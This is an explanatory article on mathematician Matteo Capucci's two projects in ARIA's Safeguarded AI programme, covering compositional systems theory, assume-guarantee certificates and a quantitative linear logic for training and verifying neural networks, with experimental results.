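# Matteo Capucci's work in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Technical Area 1

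## The Safeguarded AI programme and Capucci's two projects in it

Matteo Capucci is a mathematician who works on Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. ARIA is a public body that funds risky, long-range research. The programme concerns formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as its designers require. Engineers have done this for small pieces of critical software for decades. ARIA wants to do it for much larger systems, using AI both to design the systems and to find the proofs. Capucci leads one project in the programme's theory strand and is a team member on another.

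### The original idea

The first plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which ARIA described on an early programme page as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, is the software engineer who directed the programme until 2026. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he compares powerful AI to uranium, which is unsafe in itself but useful inside a containment vessel. The AI produces an artefact, such as a piece of software or a small neural network, and a proof about that artefact rather than about the AI's own safety. People deploy the artefact only if the proof checks.

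Suppose the artefact is a neural network that will run an electricity grid second by second. Checking it takes three steps. Ink & Switch, which hosts a public notebook for the programme, describes similar steps for supply chains.

Engineers begin with a world model, a mathematical description of how the grid and its surroundings behave. It covers how power flows through the lines, how generators respond to commands, how demand and wind vary and how often equipment fails, along with the uncertainty in each. They then write a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. It might require a less than one-in-a-million chance that the grid's frequency ever strays more than half a hertz from 50 hertz. Finally, the AI produces a proof certificate, an argument that the controller meets the specification in the world model, and a verifier checks the certificate.

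One common kind of certificate is a function V that gives every possible state of the grid a number, zero or higher. Write x for the state now, x′ for the state one moment later, and ε for the permitted risk, here one in a million. The verifier has to confirm that:

- V(x) ≤ ε at every permitted starting state;
- V(x) ≥ 1 at every state that counts as a failure;
- E[V(x′) | x] ≤ V(x) at every state, which means that V does not rise on average from one moment to the next.

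Mathematicians call a quantity with the last property a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a standard theorem, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at ε or below has a probability of at most ε of ever reaching 1, so the grid fails with probability at most ε. Finding a suitable V may take an enormous search, which is why the programme wants AI to do it. Checking V takes less work and doesn't require trusting whatever found it. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis Nora Ammann wrote in May 2026 as davidad's successor, gives the example of a neural network in charge of a power grid, where a closed-form proof may be out of reach and certificates of this sort could be used instead.

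The guarantee holds relative to the model, because the average in the last condition is taken over the model's probabilities. If the engineers treated the failures of two power lines as independent, when a single storm can bring down both, the inequality could be proved for the model and still fail on the actual grid. Davidad likewise describes the checked claim in the interview as a conditional: if the science is true, then the probability of the bad event is small.

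The guarantee is also limited to what the specification covers. A controller that kept the frequency steady by cutting off the same district at every evening peak would pass, unless somebody had written a condition against it. Ammann accepts this. She writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people must audit these.

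The programme has ways to narrow the gap between model and world. The engineers can give a range for the chance of a double line failure instead of a single figure, and ask for a certificate that holds across the whole range. They can also run a monitor beside the controller that compares incoming measurements with the model and raises an alarm when the two disagree. Even so, the guarantee still depends on the model being accurate, since a range can be too narrow and an alarm can come too late. Davidad is confident because good scientific theories are short and physicists have tested them far beyond the conditions found in any piece of infrastructure. That seems right for the current in a wire, but it is less reassuring about demand, human operators or an attacker, because no theory of comparable quality exists for them.

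### What the theorists had to deliver

A verifier can do none of this until somebody defines the languages in which people and machines write the models, specifications and certificates. ARIA gave that job to the theory strand, TA1.1, the first part of Technical Area 1. The strand's page in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists two requirements, a syntax and a formal semantics. The syntax must provide operators for building large models out of small ones, and data structures that software can store and track from version to version. For example, an engineer who replaces one wind farm in a model of the whole grid should be able to record only that change, as a programmer records an edit to a file. The semantics must assign each expression an exact mathematical meaning. Without it, nobody could prove a statement such as "this controller satisfies that specification". The languages also have to cover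 neural network controllers, so that a proof can refer to the network that will actually run.

This work was meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA funded 22 projects towards it, in very different fields. Some teams worked on foundations for probability, others on Petri nets (diagrams of tokens that move between places, often used to model industrial processes), types for communication protocols, or learning theory. One project is in philosophy. Several teams brought rival accounts of the same things, especially uncertainty, and someone would have to reconcile them.

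### Capucci and his two projects

Capucci works in applied category theory. Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them and how those maps combine, and its applied branch applies the same tools to systems made of connected parts. He held a research studentship at the University of Strathclyde from 2020 to 2024, and his earlier work was on games, learning and other systems that adjust to what they observe. He is in the programme as an independent researcher.

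The project he leads is called "Doubly Categorical Systems Logic: A Theory of Specification Languages", and ARIA names no other team member. On his homepage, which a mirror site reproduces, Capucci lists its funding as "£120,000+", or about 0.2% of the programme's budget. Engineers already have many logics for stating what a system should do. For example, the people who write the grid's software may use a logic for describing the order of events, while those who study its physics use another for describing quantities that stay within bounds. Capucci proposed a framework that would classify such logics and let them work together. He also wanted to know how statements about a system's behaviour relate to how the system is built from parts and to how one system can stand in for another.

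Capucci's framework for systems is the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), a general account of how to compose and compare them. Notes from a 2024 meeting, posted on the LocalCharts site, list him and David Jaz Myers, a mathematician at Topos Research UK, as the people developing it. Myers leads a separate TA1.1 project on the same theory. Capucci describes his own work as a close collaboration with the Topos group, though ARIA does not list him on Myers's team.

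"Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML" is larger, at "£500,000+" by the same account. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, of the University of Southampton and Heriot-Watt University, leads it with Robert Atkey of Strathclyde, who had been a co-investigator on Capucci's studentship. The other team members are Capucci and Radu Mardare of Heriot-Watt. The project concerns the neural network inside the system. Developers train a network by adjusting it until its average error on a set of examples is small, but a specification is ordinarily either true or false, so a network that is nearly right still fails it. The team wants one logic, with numbers in place of true and false, that can be used for both training and verification. It should also connect requirements on the network with requirements on the machine around it. On the grid, this means getting from "the network's output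 never jumps by more than a given amount" to "the frequency stays in its band".

### How the plan changed

ARIA had planned to spend £18 million of the budget on machine learning. According to a June 2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, the whole sum would have gone to one non-profit organisation to build the AI side of the workflow. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications were due to close. Davidad explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected general-purpose AI to soon supply many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop. He had come to think it more likely than not that he would select no applicant.

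ARIA moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1 and widened its scope at the same time. The tools had been meant for controllers of physical systems such as the electricity grid. Now they were also meant for verifying software and hardware and for auditing groups of AI agents.

The mathematician John Baez stayed out of the programme, though his own research had fed into DOTS. In August 2025 he wrote in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) that the theory seemed "poised to play a big role". By 20 November he reported in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, that all but a few teams had been "cut off from the main project" and could work on whatever they liked. Until then Myers had been expected to integrate every team's formalism, which Baez thought a huge job. The main project now consisted of a software core for programming with category theory, DOTS itself, and some example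 applications.

Baez was relaying what participants had told him and apologised in advance for mistakes, but his report is compatible with ARIA's records. In August 2026, nine months after he wrote, the project list in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* marked 15 of the 22 theory projects "Active" and seven "Closed", so most teams still had grants. ARIA probably went on paying them but stopped building its plans around their results. The programme instead kept the theory that Capucci had helped to develop.

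His own project was among the 15. The list is easy to misread because each label appears above its project's title, so the "Closed" just below Capucci's name refers to the next entry, a project on programming languages. It is less certain whether his grant is still running, because ARIA's list gives no dates for it. Another project active in August, the University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI*, had an end date of 30 September 2026.

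Davidad stepped back to become a technical adviser in early 2026, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over. ARIA assured the teams in Technical Area 1 on its *Safeguarded AI* page that their contracts, funding and objectives would not change. ARIA made bigger changes to the applications, dropping a planned call for projects on physical systems and putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects instead. Energy grids are still on its list of possible demonstrations, but a verified grid controller is no longer the programme's main goal. Ammann writes that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

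In her thesis, Ammann sets the theorists the goal of developing a common substrate in which people can express and combine many modelling languages, which sounds like DOTS. Modelling the grid, for example, takes differential equations for currents, a language of discrete switches for circuit breakers, and probability for faults and weather, and a proof about the whole grid has to draw on all of them at once. Ammann does not want to settle on any one of these languages, since that would limit what the tools could be used for. She wants the substrate to admit systems with infinitely many states, requiring only that the space of states be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover it, as the intervals from −n to n cover the real line. It should also handle uncertainty both with and without probabilities. She compares the substrate to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the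 theory on which the database language SQL is based. Her reading list of 17 works includes a paper that Capucci and Myers finished in April 2026.

The full statement of this theory was due in September 2026. Baez said that Myers, Capucci, Sophie Libkind, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on how the whole setup works. Libkind, of the Topos Institute, leads TA1.1 jointly with Myers. The thesis presumably grew out of the dissertation-length definition that ARIA had asked all 22 teams to write. In mid-2026, Davidad told the podcast that a text of "hundreds of pages" would still come out in September and that usable tools would follow at the end of 2027. The thesis seems to be late. The Topos Institute blog, a natural place to announce it, had not done so as of 25 November 2026, and no public copy has surfaced elsewhere. ARIA may have received a version privately. For now,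 readers can judge the theory only from the separate papers.

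## A logic for systems built from parts

A proof about the whole grid has to draw on several formalisms, each with its own logic. Statements about differential equations concern quantities at every instant, statements about Petri nets concern which arrangements of tokens can ever arise, and statements about Markov processes, in which each next state is random, concern probabilities. If engineers model repair crews with a Petri net, a claim such as "after a line fails, the frequency almost certainly stays in its band until a crew restores the line" needs all three, so a conclusion from one logic has to serve as a premise in another. The aim of Capucci's project is to find a structure that the formalisms and their logics share. Without one, people would need a separate translation for every pair of formalisms, which means 45 translations for ten formalisms, each with its own proof of correctness.

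### Systems, wiring and maps

DOTS provides that structure for the systems themselves. In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) leave open what a system is, since different problems call for different kinds. Applying the theory to a particular formalism requires specifying what counts as a system, what its interface is, how interfaces can interact, what composite results, and what counts as a map between systems. Libkind and Myers do this for Petri nets, differential equations and several kinds of Moore machine. A Moore machine is a device whose current state determines its output, and whose state and input together determine its next state.

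Earlier theories handled maps between systems badly. Many category theorists treat the ways of connecting systems as an operad, a collection of operations that each turn several things into one. A wiring diagram, for example, combines several systems with suitable interfaces into a composite. Operads describe assembly well but leave out maps, which compare systems. Baez and colleagues added maps in 2017, but only between systems with identical interfaces. Libkind and Myers point out that many useful maps must also change the interface.

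A trajectory of a machine, for example, is a map from a clock to the machine. The clock's states are the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on, and it displays the current moment. The map sends each moment to a state of the machine, so that the machine's rule leads from each state to the next. The clock displays numbers and the machine may display bits, so the map has to relate two different interfaces.

A safety proof can also be a map, this time out of the machine. The target can be a system with two states, "safe" and "unsafe", in which "safe" leads only to "safe" and "unsafe" can lead to either. Labelling every state of the machine as safe or unsafe gives a map to this target exactly when no step of the machine goes from a safe state to an unsafe one, which is what an engineer wants to prove. Applying the labelling to a trajectory then gives a map from the clock to the target, which stays at "safe"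 if it starts there. Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a disturbed system settles back to rest, fit the same pattern. Corfield's *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory* (2025) describes them as maps to very simple stable systems.

DOTS describes both assembly and comparison in a double category. The objects are interfaces. One kind of arrow is an interaction, such as a wiring diagram, and the other is a map between interfaces. A square records that two interactions and two maps are compatible. Corfield, who leads the programme's philosophy project, summarises the two directions of arrow as composition and behaviour. Squares let people combine maps between parts into a map between wholes. If an engineer swaps a detailed model of a generator for a coarser one, a suitable square shows how the two resulting models of the entire grid compare.

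Each formalism gets its own systems theory, so connecting a Petri net to a differential equation still requires someone to construct a translation between the two theories that respects the wiring. Libkind and Myers give general methods for constructing some of these translations. Systems that mix continuous change with discrete switching, such as a power grid with circuit breakers, were still an open problem in March 2024, according to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024).

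### Two machines in a loop

A small example, not Capucci's own, shows why a logic for composed systems is hard to get right. Machine A copies its input bit and machine B negates its input bit, each with a delay of one step. Each machine outputs its current state. Under a constant input, both settle after one step, A at the value of the input and B at the opposite value.

Now connect them in a loop, so that each machine's output is the other's input. Writing a and b for the present states and a′ and b′ for the next ones:

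a′ = b, b′ = not a

A steady state would need a = b and b = not a, which is impossible. Starting from (a, b) = (0, 0), the loop runs

(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 0)

and repeats every four steps. Two machines that always settle have produced a system that never does.

The bare fact that each machine settles could not have predicted this. Two copies of A also settle separately, and in a loop they have two steady states, (0, 0) and (1, 1). A better record notes which output goes with which input. Give each machine a matrix with a row for each constant input and a column for each output, and enter the number of steady states with that combination:

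| Machine | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A (copies) | output 0: 1, output 1: 0 | output 0: 0, output 1: 1 |
| B (negates) | output 0: 0, output 1: 1 | output 0: 1, output 1: 0 |

A's matrix is the identity, and B's swaps 0 and 1. For each input to A and output from B, their product counts the steady states when A feeds into B. Closing the loop requires B's output to equal A's input, so the number of steady states in the loop is the sum of the product's diagonal entries (the trace). Here the product is the swap, whose trace is 0. For two copies of A, the product is the identity, whose trace is 2. Both traces give the correct number of steady states without running the loop.

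In his 2025 talk *Representable Behaviour in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, given as an ARIA-funded researcher, Capucci worked out when this kind of calculation succeeds. He treats a behaviour as a map from a small system he calls a clock. A steady state is a map from a clock with one state, and a cycle of length n is a map from a clock with n states in a ring. For Moore machines, he showed that the behaviours of a whole follow exactly from those of its parts, however the parts are wired together, if and only if the clock's display reveals its complete state. Myers had proved the "if" half in 2021.

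The one-state clock passes this test, so the matrix method was guaranteed to work. A four-state ring clock that displays its position also passes. With that clock, the rows and columns of the matrices correspond to the 16 possible patterns of four bits, and the trace counts the patterns in which every bit is the opposite of the bit two steps before. There are four such patterns, one for each starting point on the cycle above.

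Suppose instead that the four-state clock has a blank display. A map from it to machine A or B can then pick out only runs in which that machine's output never changes, and those are the machine's steady states. Combining these records predicts that the loop has no behaviour of this kind. But the closed loop has no external output, so its four-state cycle counts as one, and the calculation misses it.

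This is emergence as Capucci defines it on his homepage, the failure of "a certain lax naturality constraint to be invertible". The constraint is a function that takes compatible behaviours of the parts to a behaviour of the whole. Naive composition assumes that this function is a one-to-one correspondence. In the talk, Capucci distinguishes two ways this can fail. The whole can have behaviours that no combination of recorded behaviours produces, as with the blank clock, or different combinations can produce the same behaviour of the whole.

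On this definition, emergence depends on what people record about the parts. The cycle is emergent relative to the blank clock but predictable relative to the one with a display. This makes the idea precise enough to calculate with, but it departs from the everyday sense of emergence as a property of the system alone. To study these failures, Capucci wanted to develop tools inspired by cohomology, a part of mathematics that measures obstructions to fitting local data together. His homepage lists that work as dormant.

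### What Capucci proposed

In the example, "A and B form a loop" describes how a system is built, and "the loop never settles" describes what it does. Capucci's project is about both kinds of statement. An engineer needs rules for deriving the second kind from the first and from facts about A and B. The matrix rule is valid, unlike the rule based on the blank clock. As ARIA describes it, his proposal also covers behaviour over time.

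If it succeeded, the framework would sort specification logics by the rules they support. For a given logic, an engineer could find out in advance which facts about the parts are enough to establish a fact about the whole. Two logics could then work together wherever a translation between their systems preserved the rules. Myers sketched the case of differential equations in slides for a 2025 conference. The behaviours are solutions over time intervals, a specification is a predicate on those solutions, and the resulting logic has operators for time like "always" or "eventually".

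### What he has published

The main result so far concerns safety claims that hold at every step. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, start from a method that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. A part usually behaves safely only if its surroundings cooperate, so engineers state what the part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Let φ pick out the safe states of a machine, α the acceptable inputs and γ the promised outputs. The machine has a certificate when:

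- from a state that satisfies φ, any input that satisfies α leads to another state that satisfies φ;
- every state that satisfies φ produces an output that satisfies γ.

Suppose that a generator keeps the frequency in its band as long as the controller's commands stay moderate, and that the controller keeps its commands moderate as long as the frequency stays in its band. Each part relies on the other, but the reasoning avoids circularity because the output of a Moore machine depends only on its present state. If both parts start in safe states, both guarantees hold at that step, so both assumptions hold too, and both parts are safe at the next step, where the same argument applies again.

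Capucci and Myers prove a general rule of this kind. Engineers certify each part, then check that, given the wiring, the parts' guarantees and any assumption about the outside world imply the assumptions that the parts need. If they do, the whole system is certified without a separate proof. A second rule extends a certificate for a coarse model to any detailed model that maps to it. A team could therefore prove safety for a small model of a substation and transfer the proof to a large one, provided it can show that the large model maps to the small one.

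Others had already studied assume-guarantee reasoning for Moore machines. Capucci and Myers add an explanation of why it composes. A certificate has the same shape as a machine, with one condition for the update and one for the output, so a machine with a certificate is a Moore machine in a setting where every set carries a predicate. The existing theory of wiring then applies to it. One proof covers ordinary machines, nondeterministic ones and others.

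Differential equations took more work. Here the certificate is a Lyapunov function φ, which is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. For a system that moves according to dx/dt = f(x, a), with input a, it must satisfy

rate of change of φ ≤ α(a) − κ(φ(x))

where α and κ are zero at zero and κ increases without limit. In other words, φ falls unless the input pushes it up, so small disturbances have small effects. When one part feeds another, its output acts as a disturbance, and some of the decay in κ has to absorb it. Capucci and Myers call the amount that this uses up "slack". Slacks add as parts combine, and the composite is stable only if enough decay remains, so somebody has to check this each time. The composite they work through, two stable systems in series, was already known to be stable.

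Their general theorem does not cover this case, partly because it does not allow for slack, so they built a separate double category by hand. The result has the same form as the general one, which supports the idea of a shared structure. But the need for a separate construction suggests that each new kind of specification may need new mathematics, and a framework meant to classify logics would have to reduce that work.

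The paper contains no software. The authors want to develop the cases with probability further. They also want to move from safety at every step to richer claims about whole histories by using supermartingale certificates, the kind that could bound the grid's chance of failure. A footnote credits ARIA grant MSAI-PRO-01 for Capucci's contribution. It doesn't name the project, but the paper has the same subject as the project he leads.

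Two earlier papers supply related mathematics, and neither credits ARIA on its opening pages. In *Contextful Arrows via Wreath Products*, originally titled "Contextads as Wreaths", Capucci and Myers (2024) give a general way to build double categories from maps that depend on extra context. The method applies, for example, to a machine whose settings a controller chooses. In *Organizing Physics with Open Energy-Driven Systems*, Capucci, Lynch and Spivak (2024) show how to assemble physical systems that interact through energy, and build a chain of pendulums from single ones. The funding note in this second paper lists only a US Air Force award to Spivak and Lynch.

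No full statement of the proposed logic is public. The list of Capucci's work on nLab, a wiki for category theory, did not include one when editors last revised it in March 2026, and the 300-page account of the wider theory has not appeared either. The classification of logics still seems to be at an early stage. Topos Institute's *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026) announces an August talk, not by Capucci, on how to treat hyperdoctrines as systems theories. A hyperdoctrine is a standard way to describe a logic in category theory. It assigns to each type of thing the predicates that apply to it. According to the abstract, the talk will only sketch how to extend the method to other logics.

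### Chance and independence

Trajectories are harder to define once chance is involved. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin at every step, while another tosses a fair coin once and shows the result forever. At any given step, each shows heads with probability 1/2. Over ten steps, the first shows at least one head with probability 1023/1024 and the second with probability 1/2. If heads stands for a fault, the two machines differ greatly in safety. A trajectory therefore has to include the joint probabilities of states at different times.

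In March 2024 this was unsolved in DOTS. According to the LocalCharts notes, participants did not know how to extend the idea of behaviours as maps to Markov chains, though they made some progress during the meeting. *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang 2025), a paper from outside Capucci's project, offers a solution. Wang makes each machine's update deterministic and moves the randomness into an extra input, which keeps the sources of randomness explicit. Trajectories carry joint probabilities, and a composite's trajectories follow from compatible trajectories of its parts. The method can also represent choices that nobody can assign a probability to.

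Wang combines the parts by assuming that they are independent given what passes between them. Capucci and Myers likewise multiply the probabilities of random machines that run side by side without interacting. That calculation would be wrong for two power lines in the path of one storm. Engineers can correct it by adding the storm to the model as a third machine whose output feeds both lines, but they have to know to include it.

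## A graded logic for specifying neural networks

Assume-guarantee reasoning needs a guarantee for every part of a system, and a neural network rarely has one. Suppose a network in the grid controller reads sensors and decides how much power to request from a generator. If a tiny error in a reading can make the request jump, the engineers cannot guarantee that requests to the generator will stay moderate. Training on examples does little to prevent such jumps, because it only adjusts the network to get those examples right. Capucci's second project, on Quantitative Predicate Logic, is meant to address this problem.

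The project's main result so far is in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, by Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026). They first posted the paper in May 2026 as "Quantitative Linear Logic", and by the 16 November version they had retitled it and added a fifth author, Matthew Daggitt. They thank reviewers for POPL 2027, a programming languages conference, but the paper's acceptance there is unconfirmed.

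### Turning a specification into a loss

Researchers mostly test these methods on image classifiers. A classifier for handwritten digits gives each digit a score and answers with the highest. For an image of a 3, robustness requires the score for 3 to stay highest in every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. A differentiable logic translates this specification into a loss, a number that falls as the network gets closer to satisfying it. Property-driven training then minimises the average, over all the examples, of

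prediction loss + λ × (highest specification loss within ε of the example)

where the prediction loss measures mistakes on the examples themselves and λ sets the balance. For each example, a search nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the specification loss, without leaving the permitted range. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to lower the loss at the worst image that the search found.

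DL2, a differentiable logic that Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, translates "the score for 8 is at most the score for 3" into max(s₈ − s₃, 0). It adds losses for "and" and multiplies them for "or". They proved that a specification holds exactly when its loss is zero. Training often ends with a loss above zero, though, and the theorem gives no meaning to a loss of 0.01 or 0.5. The loss is also flat wherever the specification holds, so it has no slope to guide the search from an image that passes to a nearby one that fails.

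Logics that use "max" and "min" can also give training no signal to improve on some requirements. Suppose a network violates two requirements, by 3 and by 4, and the loss for "both hold" is the larger number. A small improvement on the first requirement leaves the loss at 4.

### Softer versions of "and" and "or"

In pQLL, the logic that Capucci and his co-authors propose, truth values run from 0 (completely false) to infinity (completely true), with 1 as the neutral point. The negation of a is 1/a, and "if a then b" is b/a, which is at least 1 exactly when b is at least as true as a. One family of connectives, with its own "and" and "or", combines values by multiplication. The two differ only on 0 × ∞, where "and" gives 0 and "or" gives infinity.

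The other family softens max and min, with a number p that sets its hardness:

a or b = (a^p + b^p)^(1/p)

a and b = (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p)

For a = 3 and b = 4, these give:

| Hardness p | 3 or 4 | 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.4 |
| ∞ | 4 | 3 |

At infinite hardness the operations are exactly max and min. At p = 2, a small increase in a raises "a or b" by 0.6 times that increase, and a small increase in b raises it by 0.8 times that increase. For max, the rates are 0 and 1. At any finite p, both rates are positive as long as a and b are positive and finite, so training gets a signal from both inputs.

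In return, repeating a statement changes its value. "a or a" equals 2^(1/p) times a, which is twice a at p = 1 and about 7% more than a at p = 10. Some such cost is unavoidable. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation can be associative, smooth and strictly increasing in both inputs, and also idempotent, meaning that combining a with itself gives a. The conflict takes only a few lines to derive. Write a ∗ b for the operation. If it is associative and idempotent, then

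a ∗ (a ∗ b) = (a ∗ a) ∗ b = a ∗ b

Because the operation strictly increases in its second input, a ∗ x and a ∗ y can be equal only if x = y, so a ∗ b must equal b. The same argument from the other side shows that a ∗ b must equal a, which is impossible when a and b differ. Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity, so the value of an "and" of three or more terms could depend on where the brackets go. Capucci and colleagues instead give up idempotence, which is easier to tolerate because the error has a known size and shrinks as p grows.

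Softness also means that the value 1 no longer cleanly separates true from false. At p = 1, two alternatives with values of 0.8 combine into an "or" of 1.6, although neither reaches 1, while two requirements with values of exactly 1 combine into an "and" of 0.5. Getting a yes-or-no answer therefore requires going back to infinite hardness.

For training, Capucci and colleagues convert truth values into losses by taking the negative logarithm. A truth value of 1 becomes a loss of 0, and truer statements have negative losses. Multiplication becomes addition, and the soft "and" of two losses u and v becomes

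(1/p) log(e^(pu) + e^(pv))

Machine-learning software already uses this function, log-sum-exp. The usual prediction loss for classifiers is also a logarithm, so the two terms in the training formula are of the same kind. The gradient of "and" is split between the requirements according to how badly the network does on each. With losses of 2 and 1 at p = 1, about 73% goes to the requirement with the higher loss and 27% to the other. Losses can fall below zero, so the search still has a gradient to follow when a specification already holds.

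### Proofs that carry numbers

A translation into numbers needs rules of proof to be a logic. pQLL takes its rules from linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats assumptions as resources that a proof uses up, whereas ordinary logic lets a proof use an assumption any number of times. This suits numerical truth values because multiplying a value by itself can change it, as when 3 × 3 gives 9.

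Capucci and colleagues suggest reading a judgement as an exchange rate. If a pizza costs €5, the judgement from euros to pizzas has the value 1/5. If a pizza has eight slices, the judgement from pizzas to slices has the value 8. Chaining the two gives a judgement from euros to slices with the value 8/5. Logicians call this step, which removes the intermediate result, a cut. In pQLL, a cut multiplies the values of the judgements it chains.

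Every proof has a value, and a statement's provability is the highest value among its proofs. At p = 1, the obvious proof that A follows from "A or A" has the value 1/2, which reflects the doubling described above. *Propositional Logics for the Lawvere Quantale*, by Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2023), studies earlier logics with values from 0 to infinity. These logics assign numbers to formulas, but a judgement in them either holds or fails, and their "and" and "or" are the hard versions.

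Capucci and colleagues prove cut elimination, the theorem logicians expect of any new proof system. They show how to rewrite any proof without cuts and without lowering its value. Only finitely many proofs then need checking, so a computer can calculate the provability of any statement. It also follows that a plain falsehood has provability 0. Bailitis and colleagues have since formalised the logic and its cut elimination in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

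Another theorem shows that pQLL, the soft logic used in training, approximates a hard logic that people already understand. As p grows, the provability of each statement converges to its value at infinite hardness. That value is at least 1 exactly when the statement has a proof in a variant of multiplicative additive linear logic, which is linear logic without the operators for reusing assumptions. The variant adds two rules for combining proofs.

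Capucci and colleagues define the degree to which a network satisfies a specification as e^(−loss). They fix one input and add axioms that record the network's outputs and the correct label, then prove the adequacy theorem, which says that this degree equals the specification's provability from those axioms. Suppose that the network scores the correct digit, 3, above 8 by 0.5 and above 5 by 2, and ignore the other digits. The requirements that 3 outscore 8 and that 3 outscore 5 have losses of −0.5 and −2, so their degrees are about 1.65 and 7.39. Their "and" has degree 1.35 at p = 1 and 1.65 at infinite hardness. If training lowers a loss from 0.5 to 0.3, the specification still fails because the loss is above zero, but its degree of satisfaction rises from 0.61 to 0.74.

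This solves the problem with DL2's guarantee, but only partly by proof. Capucci and colleagues define the link between loss and degree, and the theorem then connects degree to proof. To get the theorem, they had to add a rule to the logic, and they describe that rule's status as their most pressing puzzle. The degree is also not a probability. Doubling all of the network's scores would leave its answers unchanged but raise the degree at infinite hardness from 1.65 to 2.72.

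Capucci and colleagues also state a yes-or-no version, in which any degree above zero counts as satisfaction. Every network with a finite loss passes, so the test does not separate good networks from bad ones. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful criterion, proving that a specification is true in the ordinary sense exactly when its loss at infinite hardness is zero or less.

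The bigger limit is that the adequacy theorem covers only propositional specifications, which concern one input at a time. The logic can't express "for every image within ε", so training relies on the search for the worst image instead, and the search can miss it. A low final loss therefore doesn't prove that the network is robust, and somebody still has to run a verifier. Verifying the network also doesn't verify the rest of the system it is deployed in.

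Capucci and colleagues intend their theorem for Vehicle, a language that Daggitt, Atkey, Komendantskaya and others developed. Engineers write a specification once in Vehicle, which translates it into a loss for training, queries for a verifier and code for a proof assistant. Capucci and colleagues define pQLL's operations in Vehicle in about twenty lines. They see the theorem as a first step towards explaining why a network trained on the loss should do better with the verifier.

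### Experiments

Flinkow and colleagues tested whether it does. Capucci and his co-authors call this evaluation independent, although he and Komendantskaya co-wrote both papers. The team trained small classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes and shoes) and 340 photographs they took of dice. They compared pQLL with DL2, four fuzzy logics and Varnai and Dimarogonas's operations, known as STL after the signal temporal logic they were designed for. They also trained a baseline network on the examples alone. They used the same settings for every logic and scaled the specification's gradient to half the size of the prediction gradient.

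They then ran Marabou, a verifier that either proves the specification for every image within ε or finds a counterexample, with a time limit of 30 seconds. The table gives the percentage of sampled test images for which Marabou found a proof, as a mean and standard deviation over five training runs. The hardness of pQLL and the equivalent parameter of STL are both 5.

| Specification | Baseline | DL2 | STL | pQLL |
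|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct digit scores highest (MNIST, ε = 0.2) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 |
| Correct digit scores above a fixed threshold (MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 93.4 ± 9.4 |
| Correct item outscores all items of the other type, clothing or footwear (Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1) | 19.0 ± 0.0 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 87.2 ± 12.3 |
| Never two opposite faces of a die (ε = 4/255) | 12.4 ± 12.1 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 73.5 ± 19.0 | 69.7 ± 17.4 |
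| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces (ε = 4/255) | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 14.7 ± 10.3 |

pQLL has a large lead on two specifications, the first and the one about clothing and footwear. Flinkow and colleagues write that it beat every other logic on all the constraints they tested, which goes further than these figures. It ties with STL on the threshold specification, as it should, because that specification contains no "and" or "or" and the two logics turn it into the same loss. On "never two opposite faces" STL is slightly ahead at this setting, and the best results at any hardness are almost equal, at 82.9% for pQLL and 82.4% for STL. The lead on "exactly one" is small compared with the variation between runs.

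The improvements came with some loss of accuracy. On the clothing specification, pQLL classified 85.2% of images correctly, against 87.4% for the baseline. On the first specification, it classified 96.1% correctly, against 97.6% for the baseline.

The experiments also show that a failed search for counterexamples can be misleading. With the product fuzzy logic, a search guided by that logic's loss failed to break the first specification on 94.3% of the test images. Marabou could not prove the specification for any of the images it checked, and it found counterexamples for almost all of them. A search guided by pQLL on the same networks failed on only 0.3% of images. This fits the point about flat losses, since a fuzzy loss stops changing once the specification holds and then gives the search no direction to follow. It also suggests that pQLL could be useful for testing networks trained in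 other ways.

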